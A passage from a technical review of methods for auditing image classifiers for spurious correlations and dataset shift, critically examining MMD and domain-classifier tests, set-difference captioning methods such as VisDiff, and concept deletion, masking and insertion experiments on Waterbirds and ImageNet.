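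The result on Waterbirds is much weaker than Parent and colleagues suggest when they describe it as recovering the known spurious correlation. SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the test images, but they report only that these entities were frequent, with no shift in any ranking. One would expect a captioner to mention water and trees often when describing birds in front of lakes and forests, whether or not any model links those backgrounds to a type of bird.

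Finally, Parent and colleagues tested how well the entities predict which images a CLIP model ranks in the top 5%. They trained a classifier on each image's similarity to the 16 entities with the largest shifts. Its AUROC averaged 0.93 over six queries, while an adaptation of Domino with 16 features averaged 0.79. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random top image above a random other image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

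This shows that the entities carry information about the ranking, but not that they are spurious. For the query "person", the top entities in one dataset included "young girl". A young girl is a person, so the two phrases probably have similar embeddings and would produce similar rankings even without a spurious correlation. Comparing the result with 16 randomly chosen entities would show how much of the 0.93 is due to SPELUNKA's selection. With only the two strongest entities, the AUROC for "jewelry" was 0.56, close to chance.

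### Using rankings to audit a classifier

An auditor could apply the same comparison to a classifier by ranking the images of one class by their class score. This would use waterbirds on land that the classifier gets right with a low score, which an error-based method counts as successes. But the images would still have to include some waterbirds on land. If all the waterbirds are on water, the share of water is 100% in both the top results and the whole class, so the shift is zero.

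Rare counterexamples also limit the size of the shift. In the validation set with 13 waterbirds on land and 264 on water, water appears in 95% of the waterbird images. Its share in the top results can therefore rise by at most 4.7 points, just below SPELUNKA's usual minimum of 5. The bottom of the ranking is more informative. If the classifier relies on water and all 13 waterbirds on land are among its 20 lowest scores, land backgrounds make up 65% of that group, compared with 5% of the whole class.

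## Comparing training and test data

An auditor can also compare a classifier's training images with the images it later classifies. The auditor must detect a distribution shift, describe it in words, and judge whether it will cause errors. A statistical test can show that two datasets differ without showing how, and even an accurate description doesn't show whether the difference affects the classifier.

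Waterbirds is a useful example because the difference between its training and test data is known. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on a background that matches their habitat, compared with half in the test data.

### Detecting a shift

A *two-sample test* estimates how likely two samples would be to differ as much as they do if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on small images. One of them, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), works on any vectors, including embeddings. With $z_1,\dots,z_m$ for the training embeddings and $z'_1,\dots,z'_n$ for the test embeddings, its estimate is

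$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(z'_i,z'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(z_i,z'_j).$$

The *kernel* $\kappa$ measures how similar two embeddings are. Rabanser and colleagues used $\kappa(z,z')=\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/\sigma)$, where the *bandwidth* $\sigma$ is the median distance between points. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the sum of the average similarities within the two datasets, minus twice the average similarity between them. If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, the result is $0.60+0.58-1.10=0.08$. The result is close to zero when both samples come from the same distribution.

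The MMD varies by chance even when both sets come from the same distribution, so the auditor needs a threshold. A *permutation test* finds one by pooling the two sets of embeddings, shuffling them, splitting them into sets of the original sizes and computing the MMD again. After 1,000 shuffles, the threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffled MMDs exceed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also uses 1,000 permutations, but only of reference embeddings, so it can set the threshold before any new data arrive.

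Shuffling assumes that the images are independent. If a camera took ten nearly identical pictures of each bird, shuffling the pictures individually would make the threshold too low and cause false alarms. The auditor should instead shuffle each set of ten as a unit.

An MMD value without a threshold can be misleading. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions about images, reports MMD scores of 20.0 to 20.2 for data similar to the training data and 23.0 to 23.8 for the most distant dataset. It multiplies the scores by 10,000 and uses 1,000 examples per dataset. If no two different points were similar, an estimate that includes each point's similarity to itself would be at least $2/1000$, or 20 on this scale. Most of each score therefore probably reflects the sample size rather than the shift. The formula above avoids this by leaving out the terms with $i=j$.

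The other common test uses a classifier, called a *domain classifier*, to tell the datasets apart. The auditor trains it on half of the embeddings from each dataset and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the datasets have the same distribution and size, it should get about 50% right. Rabanser and colleagues used a binomial test to decide whether the accuracy was above chance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a permutation test, which shuffles the labels that record which dataset each example came from. It does only 60–80 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is over 0.01, which is too large for an auditor who has to correct for many tests.

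Both tests need a lot of data. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts such as rotation, noise and missing classes in two image datasets. The domain classifier detected 21% of the shifts with 100 test images and 67% with 10,000. MMD, with its best choice of image features, detected 43% with 100 images and 61% with 1,000. Simple tests on each output probability of the original image classifier did better overall, detecting 47% with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. But even with 10,000 images, they detected the removal of images from one class only 70% of the time. This is discouraging for shortcut audits, which also look for changes in the mix of familiar images.

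Researchers have since applied similar measures to CLIP embeddings. *Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025) uses MMD to compare collections of artworks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) ranks datasets by their distance from the training data, and three CLIP encoders gave similar rankings (rank correlation at least 0.83). A distance based on similarity to the class names varied too much between encoders to use alone. These comparisons involve whole datasets from different sources, so the encoders may not agree as closely on subtle shifts.

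Tests on whole datasets differ from outlier detectors, which score each image separately. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates both kinds on satellite images. An outlier detector would be a poor choice for Waterbirds, because its training set already contains a small number of waterbirds on land.

### Comparing concept weights class by class

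A positive test doesn't reveal what changed. It could be the backgrounds, or just the level of image compression, which also leaves traces in CLIP embeddings. SpLiCE, which writes each embedding as a weighted list of words, offers a simple way to find out. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the weights over each class in each part of Waterbirds and measured the distance between the averages:

| Class | Training and validation | Training and test | Validation and test |
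|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.0182 | 0.0182 | 0.005 |
| Waterbird | 0.0229 | 0.0188 | 0.009 |

The training set differs from the validation and test sets, as expected, because only the training set links birds to backgrounds. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how large the distances would be by chance, but we can estimate this from the number of images. If the weights of individual images vary equally in every set, the chance distance between sets of $n_1$ and $n_2$ images is proportional to $\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$. The validation and test sets have 933 and 4,510 landbirds, and 266 and 1,284 waterbirds, so the chance distance between them should be about 1.9 times as large for waterbirds. The reported distances between these two sets differ by a factor of 1.8, so they are probably almost entirely due to chance.

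By the same rule, the distances between training and test expected by chance are about 0.003 for landbirds and 0.005 for waterbirds. The measured distances are 0.018 and 0.019, so this shift is very unlikely to be noise. For a dataset whose history is unknown, an auditor should estimate the chance distance by shuffling each class's images between the two sets, as in the permutation test.

The weights of individual words show what changed. For "bamboo", Bhalla and colleagues report:

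| Class | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbird | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

These weights closely follow the share of land backgrounds in each class. For landbirds, that share falls from 95% in training to 50% in the test set, and the weight also falls by about half. For waterbirds, the share rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%, and the weight rises about elevenfold.

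Comparing each class separately matters because an average over all birds can hide changes within a class. The average weight of "bamboo" falls from about 0.015 in the training set to 0.010 in the test set. This correctly indicates that the test set has fewer forests, but it doesn't show that waterbirds appear in forests far more often than they did in training.

Bhalla and colleagues also tracked concepts over time in Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012. For each year, they compared the weights of "convertible" and "yellow", as a share of all weights, with the actual percentages of convertibles and yellow cars. The weights and percentages followed similar trends, and the weights reflected a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

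This suggests that the weights can show whether a concept is becoming more common. They can't show how common it is, because the scale of the weights has no meaningful unit, as Bhalla and colleagues note. The evidence is also limited to a plot of two easily visible concepts, without a correlation coefficient. A fuller test would track hundreds of concepts and count how often a concept's weight changes when the share of images containing it doesn't.

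### Describing the difference in sentences

Some differences between datasets are easier to express in a phrase, such as "people posing for a picture", than in single words. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) introduced an early method for finding such phrases. The method collects candidate sentences from image labels and a language model, then pairs each with its negation, for example "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass". It projects the image embeddings of both datasets onto the difference between the two text embeddings and uses a t-test to compare the sizes of the projections.

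Zhu and colleagues tested GSCLIP on pairs of image sets showing the same object in different contexts, with an average of 66 candidate descriptions per object. It ranked a correct description first in 30% of cases and among the top five in 63%. A description counted as correct if it named the context of either set, so random guessing would achieve about 3% and 15%. GSCLIP does much better than chance, but only when someone supplies a short list containing a correct description. It also discards the sign of each projection, so a high rank for "grass" doesn't show which dataset contains more grass.

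VisDiff, the method of Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, doesn't need a list. It has two stages:

1. The *proposer* captions 20 random images from each dataset, and a language model suggests differences between the two sets of captions. This is repeated with new samples.
2. The *ranker* uses CLIP to compare every image in both datasets with each suggestion. It drops suggestions whose average similarity doesn't differ significantly, and ranks the rest by AUROC, using similarity to the suggestion to tell the two datasets apart.

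Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 150 pairs of image sets at three levels of difficulty. On the hardest pairs, which had differences such as yoga versus meditation, VisDiff ranked a correct description first in 61% of cases and among the top five in 80%. A language model graded the answers, and its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with those of human judges. Subtracting one set's average embedding from the other's and turning the result into text worked much worse, with 12% correct, which Dunlap and colleagues explain by saying that "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning.

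Nearly every image in these tests showed the difference, but real differences are often rare, and the proposer can easily miss them. A concept present in 1% of images is absent from 82% of random samples of 20. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rarity in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* by adding irrelevant images to both sets. Accuracy stayed stable until about half of the images were irrelevant, then dropped rapidly. In one driving dataset they cite, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

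Truetsch and colleagues used their method to compare pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. Its top eight descriptions included people in work vests and people in T-shirts, and the researchers confirmed all eight using labels and public statistics. Yet some of these descriptions had an AUROC of only about 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This is normal for a concept that appears in few images. If CLIP recognised the concept perfectly, the AUROC would be $0.5+(s_A-s_B)/2$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of images in each dataset that contain the concept, so 0.54 corresponds to a difference of 8 percentage points. A score near 0.5 is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to dismiss a description.

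A model can also describe a difference that doesn't exist. Truetsch and colleagues mixed the images from two sets until the sets were statistically identical, then gave both to a vision-language model. Without a ranker, the model still named the original difference in 35% of cases, probably because it recognised two clusters of images within the mixture. The ranker is therefore important for avoiding false alarms as well as ordering the suggestions. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) changes the proposer instead, giving it a structured summary of each set in place of individual captions. This produced better descriptions in five of six comparisons.

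*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect rare differences between datasets. It passes the CLIP embeddings of all images through a sparse autoencoder and finds the units whose activations differ most between the datasets. It names each unit with the five most similar words from a list of 20,000. A second branch trains a domain classifier and captions only the ten images most typical of each dataset.

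Flora and colleagues tested this on pairs such as dogs with and without surfboards, where the concept appeared in as few as 5% of the images. They scored each answer by the similarity of its text embedding to that of the correct word. The average score was 0.55 for the autoencoder branch, 0.30 for VisDiff and 0.68 for the two combined. The autoencoder branch took about one hour and VisDiff took 5.4 hours.

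The similarity scores make the results look better than they are. When the correct answer was "horse", LatentDiff's answer "pasture" scored 0.58, above the average for its autoencoder branch. "Pasture" may still be useful, since horses often stand in pastures, but a score of 0.55 doesn't mean the method usually names the right object. LatentDiff's top five answers included the exact word in only 24% of cases, compared with 12% for GSCLIP. A baseline with randomly chosen units would help, because the best match among many words will often resemble the answer by chance.

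### A harmful shift that leaves the mean unchanged

In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 birds on water (85%) are waterbirds. In the test set, 642 of the 2,897 birds on water (22%) are waterbirds. The overall share of waterbirds is similar in the two sets, at 23% in training and 22% in test. A water background multiplies the odds that a bird is a waterbird by 19 in the training set but leaves them unchanged in the test set, where the background carries no information about whether the bird is a waterbird.

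Water backgrounds are more common in the test set than in the training set, and they are no longer correlated with waterbirds. We can separate the effects of these changes using two imaginary datasets. The first has as much water as the test set but keeps the training set's correlation. The second has exactly the same birds and backgrounds as the training set but pairs them at random. To calculate a classifier's accuracy on each, we can reuse the invented group accuracies from the first section, which range from 99% for landbirds on land to 40% for waterbirds on land.

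| Dataset | Share of waterbirds | Share of water backgrounds | Waterbirds among birds on water | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 23% | 26% | 85% | 96.9% |
| More water, same link | 43% | 50% | 85% | 95.8% |
| Random pairing | 23% | 26% | 23% | 84.9% |
| Test set | 22% | 50% | 22% | 84.7% |

Almost the entire loss of accuracy comes from the pairing. But a comparison of average embeddings can't detect it. Suppose that an embedding is the sum of a bird part $u_y$ and a background part $v_a$, which is roughly true for CLIP. The average embedding is then

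$$\mathbb{E}[z]=\sum_y P(y)\,u_y+\sum_a P(a)\,v_a .$$

The average embedding depends on how common each type of bird and each background is, but not on which bird appears with which background. Pairing them at random therefore leaves the average exactly the same, while accuracy falls by 12 points. In the second row of the table, the average moves considerably but accuracy falls by only about one point.

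A linear domain classifier has the same weakness. If the training and test averages are equal, logistic regression does best with all its weights at zero, so it can't beat 50% accuracy. A classifier that recognised each combination of bird and background could reach 66%. A nonlinear method, such as one based on nearest neighbours, can in principle detect the new pairing.

So can MMD with the kernel above, but the signal may be weak. Suppose the bird and background parts are at right angles and nothing else varies. Let $\kappa_u$ be the kernel's similarity for two images that differ only in the type of bird, and $\kappa_v$ for two that differ only in the background. The new pairing changes each group's share by $\delta=0.16$, and

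$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=4\delta^2(1-\kappa_u)(1-\kappa_v).$$

If both similarities are 0.9, this is 0.001. Raising the share of water from 26% to 50% while keeping the pairing random gives 0.011. The test is therefore much more sensitive to the less harmful change. A smaller bandwidth lowers both similarities and strengthens the signal, but usually adds noise. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) derives a rule for choosing the bandwidth from the scale of the change and the share of the data it affects.

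Even a sentence that describes the change correctly can fail VisDiff's ranking. Suppose the text embedding of "a waterbird in a forest" is also a sum of two parts, and each part adds equally to the similarity. In the randomly paired data, more images match both parts of the sentence, but more also match neither. The average similarity doesn't change and the AUROC is 0.50, so VisDiff would discard the sentence.

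The solution is to compare the datasets within each class, as Bhalla and colleagues do for Waterbirds and Dunlap and colleagues do for ImageNet. Among waterbirds, pairing birds with backgrounds at random lowers the share of water backgrounds from 95% to 26%, which changes the class average substantially. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) instead applies an MMD test to features and labels together. On 137.5 million rows from an online shop, the test detected strong simulated changes 80.4% of the time with a 3.2% false alarm rate, but it became unreliable when the changes affected less than 0.6% of the data.

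Both solutions need correct labels for the test images. Using the classifier's own predictions instead can be misleading. For example, a classifier might predict "waterbird" whenever the background is water. All its predicted waterbirds are then on water in both datasets, so a comparison by predicted class finds no change in the backgrounds. The comparison finds a change in the birds, because real waterbirds make up 85% of the predicted ones in the training set and 23% after random pairing. The auditor would notice a shift, but the description of that shift wouldn't mention water or land. Monitoring only how often the classifier predicts each class would raise no alarm, since it predicts "waterbird" for 26% of the images in both datasets, even though its accuracy falls from 95% on the training set to 63% on the randomly paired data.

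### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many detectable shifts do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. They also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. Their procedure for judging harm classified this shift as harmless too. With a large sample, even a small shift can produce a tiny p-value.

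CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set designed to match the original CIFAR-10, but *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) notes that many classifiers are less accurate on it.

A description of how two datasets differ can help to estimate how much the difference harms accuracy. ImageNetV2 is a similar attempt to recreate ImageNet, and models trained on ImageNet are 11–14% less accurate on it. VisDiff's top description of the difference was "photos taken from Instagram", and for several classes it reported more people in the pictures. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that the newer photographs may explain the drop. They also found that, within ImageNet, a standard network correctly classified 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of those without. Even if the share of pictures with people rose from 0% to 100%, an effect of this size would lower accuracy by less than 3 points, so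 more people in the pictures can explain only a small part of the drop. Other features of Instagram photographs might explain more.

An auditor who can label some test images can measure the harm from a shift directly. Rabanser and colleagues recommend labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the test set and checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless shifts and needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample.

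On Waterbirds, however, a linear domain classifier would select the wrong images. If each embedding is a bird part plus a background part, we can calculate the probabilities that the best logistic regression would give, weighting both datasets equally:

| Group | Probability of coming from the test set, logistic regression | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 73% | 91% |
| Waterbird on water | 57% | 33% |
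| Landbird on land | 42% | 35% |
| Waterbird on land | 26% | 90% |

The logistic regression separates the training and test sets mostly by water, which is more common in the test set. It ranks waterbirds on land last, although they are typical of the test set and the group most likely to be misclassified because of the shortcut. An auditor who labelled only the top-ranked images would never see them. A nonlinear domain classifier or a random sample of images from each class can avoid this mistake.

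If an auditor already suspects a concept, a few labels are enough to check whether its link to the class has changed. For example, the auditor could pick 20 random test images with water and identify the birds. About 17 of them would be waterbirds if the link from the training set still held, but in the Waterbirds test set about four would be.

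## Testing whether a suspected concept changes predictions

A change in the link between water and waterbirds harms only a classifier that uses water. "Water" can appear on a list of suspected concepts even if the classifier doesn't use it. The word may rank high because CLIP's text encoder associates it with waterbirds, or because pictures taken on lakes are brighter and the classifier responds to the brightness. A suspected concept is therefore a hypothesis, and the most direct way to test it is to change the concept, keep everything else the same, and see whether the predictions change.

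In practice, something else nearly always changes too, so each kind of test needs its own control:

| Intervention | What else could change the predictions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the concept from the embedding or probe | Deleting anything can shift predictions towards one class | Delete other concepts of similar strength |
| Mask the concept in the image | The mask itself looks unusual | Mask an equal area elsewhere |
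| Add the concept to the image | Any new object draws attention from the main one | Add a different object in the same place |
| Train the classifier not to use the concept | Any penalty or extra data may help | Penalise random concepts, or use the same data with ordinary training |

### Deleting a direction from the embedding

If a concept has the direction $v$, scaled to length 1, the simplest way to delete it from an embedding is projection:

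$$z'=z-(z\cdot v)\,v .$$

The new embedding has no component along $v$. For a linear probe with $n=w_{\text{waterbird}}-w_{\text{landbird}}$, the score difference between the classes becomes

$$n\cdot z'=n\cdot z-(z\cdot v)(n\cdot v).$$

An auditor can delete the concept direction $v$ from either the embedding or the probe's weights $n$, because replacing $n$ with $n-(n\cdot v)v$ and leaving the embedding unchanged gives the same score. The deletion changes the score only if the image contains the concept and the probe's weight on it is nonzero.

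Projection does harm when $v$ overlaps the direction that separates the classes. For example, suppose an invented space has two coordinates, the bird's body (positive for waterbirds) and the background (positive for water). A probe with $n=(0.5,\,0.8)$ predicts "waterbird" when its score is positive.

| Image | $z$ | Score before | After deleting $(0,\,1)$ | After deleting $(0.6,\,0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
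| Waterbird on water | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Waterbird on land | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.08 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Landbird on water | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| Landbird on land | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.88 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

The original probe misclassifies both rare groups. Deleting the pure background direction corrects them. The last column uses a "water" direction that also partly encodes a waterbird's body, as a text embedding might. Deleting it makes all four answers wrong, so an auditor could mistakenly conclude that birds can't be recognised without water. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so the damage is usually smaller.

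One remedy is to estimate the direction $u$ that separates the birds themselves, for example from cut-out birds on random backgrounds, and to delete only the part of $v$ perpendicular to $u$. If $u=(1,\,0)$ and $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, that part is $(0,\,0.8)$, which has the correct direction.

A harmless concept about as prominent in the images as the suspected one, such as "yellow", is a fairer control for projection than a random direction. A random direction is too weak a control because, in a 512-dimensional space, it accounts on average for only 1/512 of an embedding's squared length, so deleting it changes almost nothing.

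### Deleting named concepts on Waterbirds

Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "forest" and related words from a SpLiCE-based probe. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, and accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%.

They chose the words knowing that land backgrounds were the shortcut, and they report results for only two of the four groups. Deleting forest words can't change the score of an image that has no weight on those words, so the scores for most images of landbirds on water probably didn't change. If the probe also used "water", that half of the shortcut remained.

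Chen and colleagues report results for the same two groups after several other deletions. They collected the units that were important for training images with water backgrounds and those important for images with land backgrounds. They then replaced the activation of every unit that appeared in only one set with that unit's average. They did this with their concept circuits and with two kinds of sparse autoencoder. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units chosen at random from the highly active ones.

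Missing groups make these results hard to interpret, because a deletion can raise accuracy on waterbirds on land just by making the probe predict "waterbird" more often. We can roughly estimate this effect by assuming that the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 97% on landbirds on land then corresponds to a shift of 0.17 standard deviations towards "waterbird". The same shift would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 55%, even if the probe used the background as much as before. The last column gives this estimate for each deletion.

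| Deleted concepts | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on land, from the shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% | |
| Forest words (SpLiCE) | 97% | 60% | 55% |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 99% | 53% | 37% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder units | 97% | 56% | 55% |
| Concept circuit units | 95% | 71% | 64% |
| Random units | 100% | 22% | below 28% |

The published accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, which makes most of the estimates uncertain by 6 to 12 points. The results for SpLiCE and the BatchTopK autoencoder could therefore be explained by a shift alone. The concept circuits do slightly better than rounding can explain. The ordinary autoencoder has the smallest reported gain but exceeds its estimate by the most, because accuracy rose in both groups.

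The random deletion seems only to have shifted the probe's answers towards "landbird". Removing active units isn't harmless, but 22% is a poor baseline for judging the concept circuits, since the undamaged probe scored 48%. An auditor should report results for all four groups, or adjust the decision threshold after each deletion so that the overall share of "waterbird" answers stays the same.

Chen and colleagues' selection rule could also delete features of the birds. Most of the training birds on water are waterbirds, and nearly all of those on land are landbirds, so a unit that responds to webbed feet would often be important for the water images and rarely for the land images. Selecting equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background would avoid this. The rule also needs background labels.

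The figures for SpLiCE and the original probe in this comparison are identical to those Bhalla and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues may have copied them instead of repeating the experiment, in which case the rows don't all describe the same probe.

### Deletions from a zero-shot classifier

The researchers behind Varimax and SITH tested their deletions on zero-shot classifiers, whose shortcuts come from CLIP's own training. These are the worst-group accuracies, this time over all four groups:

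| Deleted concepts | Encoder | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background concepts (Varimax) | ViT-B/32 | 38.1% | 60.7% | 39.0% |
| Whole attention heads (TextSpan) | ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 68.0% | |
| Background directions within heads (SITH) | ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 70.6% | 45.1% |

The two controls rule out different explanations. Varimax rebuilds each embedding from 50 concepts, which loses information before any are deleted. The 39.0% is the accuracy after rebuilding alone, so that loss doesn't explain the improvement. Also deleting the same number of other concepts would be useful. Gentile and colleagues included such a control for SITH. They deleted equally many random directions, five times, and worst-group accuracy fell slightly. Deleting background directions also raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%.

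Both results are better evidence than the two-group results for probes, because shifting predictions towards one class usually lowers accuracy on the other. But a zero-shot classifier's threshold may be badly placed to begin with, so part of the gain could come from moving it.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* reports two further tests of Varimax. The CelebA test used eyeglasses as the spurious attribute for hair colour, whereas most studies use gender. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with the rebuilt embeddings and 75.1% after the eyeglasses concepts were deleted, so the test gives no sign that eyeglasses mattered and no evidence about gender.

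In the paper's test on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras with 182 classes, deleting location-related concepts raised accuracy from 3.8% after rebuilding to 18.8%. But the average recall over classes was only 0.006, close to the 1/182 (about 0.0055) that a classifier would score by giving the same answer for every photograph. The deletion may simply have made CLIP predict a common class more often.

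### Masking parts of the image

Deleting a direction tests a concept only as well as the direction represents it. Masking part of the image avoids this problem, but a grey or blurred area is itself unusual and may change the prediction. Vision transformers turn an image into a list of patch vectors, called *tokens*, and can process the list with some tokens missing, so the tokens for that part of the image can be left out instead.

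Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to measure the influence of each patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 tokens in the network they describe. They leave out one token at a time and record how much the predicted probability of the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}.$$

Then they compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box with those outside it. One index divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other does the same with the maximum:

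$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{k\in\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\operatorname{mean}_{k\in\text{inside}}\Delta_k},\qquad
\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\in\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\in\text{inside}}\Delta_k}.$$

A value above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. The two indices can disagree. Suppose the 50 tokens inside the box have an average influence of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.04. The 146 tokens outside average 0.001, but one of them, which contains a photographer's signature, has an influence of 0.12. The average-based index is 0.25, which looks harmless, but the maximum-based index is 3.

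Kang and colleagues found ImageNet classes in which several models' predictions for many images depended strongly on cues outside the object, such as watermarks. Networks with the same architecture also differed substantially depending on how they were trained.

Removing one token at a time works well for a small cue like a signature but badly for a large one like water. If 100 patches show water and any one of them is enough for the classifier, removing a single patch changes nothing, so each gets an influence of zero even if removing all 100 would reverse the prediction. Kang and colleagues note that their measure captures only the first-order part of the Shapley value and leaves out interactions between tokens. To test a background, an auditor should remove the whole suspected region at once and compare the effect with that of removing equally many patches that don't show the concept.

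The bounding box is also only a rough guide. Its corners usually contain background, which the indices count as part of the object. If the box covers almost the entire picture, little remains outside it to test. Someone also still has to inspect an influential patch outside the box to identify what it contains.

### Adding the concept to an image

If firemen make a classifier predict "fire truck", adding firemen to a picture of something else should produce the same prediction. Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the suspected concepts identified by BEE in this way, using a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. They generated 1,000 pictures for each prompt with FLUX.1-dev and checked them by hand, partly to make sure that none contained the class suggested by the concept.

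| Animal | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Suggested wrong class, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The classifier never gave the suggested wrong answer for pictures without the added concept. The peafowl result is by far the clearest. The classifier labeled 93.4% of the peafowl pictures with firemen "fire truck", and only 1.3% something other than "fire truck" or "peafowl". If the firemen were merely a distraction, the classifier would be unlikely to pick the same wrong answer so often from 1,000 classes.

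In the other two cases, more than half of the pictures got some third answer. Some of these answers may have correctly named another object in the picture, because the prompts asked for pasta and for a man in a chair, and ImageNet has classes for carbonara and rocking chairs. The fall in accuracy exaggerates the effect of the shortcut in these cases, and the share of pictures assigned to the suggested wrong class is a better measure.

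Composition could explain part of the fall even for the peafowl. When a picture has two subjects, each is usually smaller and further from the centre. The embedding also represents both. If it is roughly the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the peafowl and one for the firemen, rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the peafowl vector to 0.71. Adding any other subject would have a similar effect.

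Results from other ImageNet classifiers limit how much composition can explain. On the same pictures of peafowl and firemen, accuracy ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, a network from the early 2010s, to 99.6% for the best models, so the birds must be clearly recognisable. Two models with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training scored 30.1% and 80.1%. However, weaker models may be worse at crowded scenes in general, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that they all use the firemen shortcut.

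Artefacts common to all FLUX pictures can't explain the errors, because the classifier recognised every peafowl in the pictures without firemen. But pictures with firemen may also contain red equipment, hoses or station doors, and the classifier could be responding to those. Păduraru and colleagues repeated the test with 40 pictures from ChatGPT-4o, half of them with a firefighter. Accuracy was 100% without a firefighter and 50% with one, and the classifier labelled every misclassified picture "fire truck". They report the same rates for photographs from the news, but don't say how many they used.

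Results from the second generator support the existence of the shortcut but not its size. With 20 pictures, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%, well above the 5.3% for FLUX. The error rate evidently depends on what the pictures look like. A stronger test would replace the firemen's uniforms in each picture with ordinary clothes and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer changed back to "peafowl", neither the number of people nor the layout could be responsible for the error.

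The three cases also can't show how many of BEE's suspected concepts actually change predictions. The method had hundreds of thousands of candidate phrases for ImageNet, and it could find a few striking examples even if many of the concepts it listed were false alarms. Testing a random sample of the listed concepts would give an estimate.

Adding a concept is easier in text, where a phrase can be inserted without disturbing the rest. Păduraru and colleagues added "chest examination" to every note in a set of medical reports. The phrase doesn't change any diagnosis, but a text classifier's share of recognised "no finding" notes rose by 2.1%, and its share of recognised "finding" notes fell by 2.2%. A neutral phrase of the same length would be the appropriate control.

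Zero-shot descriptions built with BEE's concepts reached 50.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when they paired each class with both its own typical backgrounds and those of the other class. With only the typical backgrounds, such as a waterbird in a pond and a landbird in a forest, accuracy fell to 16.7%, less than half of what it was without any background words. The background words clearly influence the result, but this tests the text side of CLIP and doesn't show what a trained probe uses.

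### Training the classifier not to use the concept

If a suspected concept causes errors, preventing a classifier from using it should reduce them. Păduraru and colleagues tried this after removing all counterexamples from the training data, so that the background predicted the type of bird perfectly. This is the hardest setting, because nothing in the data indicates whether the classifier should recognise birds or backgrounds.

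They added a penalty that keeps each suspected concept $c$ equally similar to all $K$ class weight vectors:

$$L(c)=\frac{100^2}{K}\sum_{k}\Big(w_k\cdot c-\frac1K\sum_{j}w_j\cdot c\Big)^2 .$$

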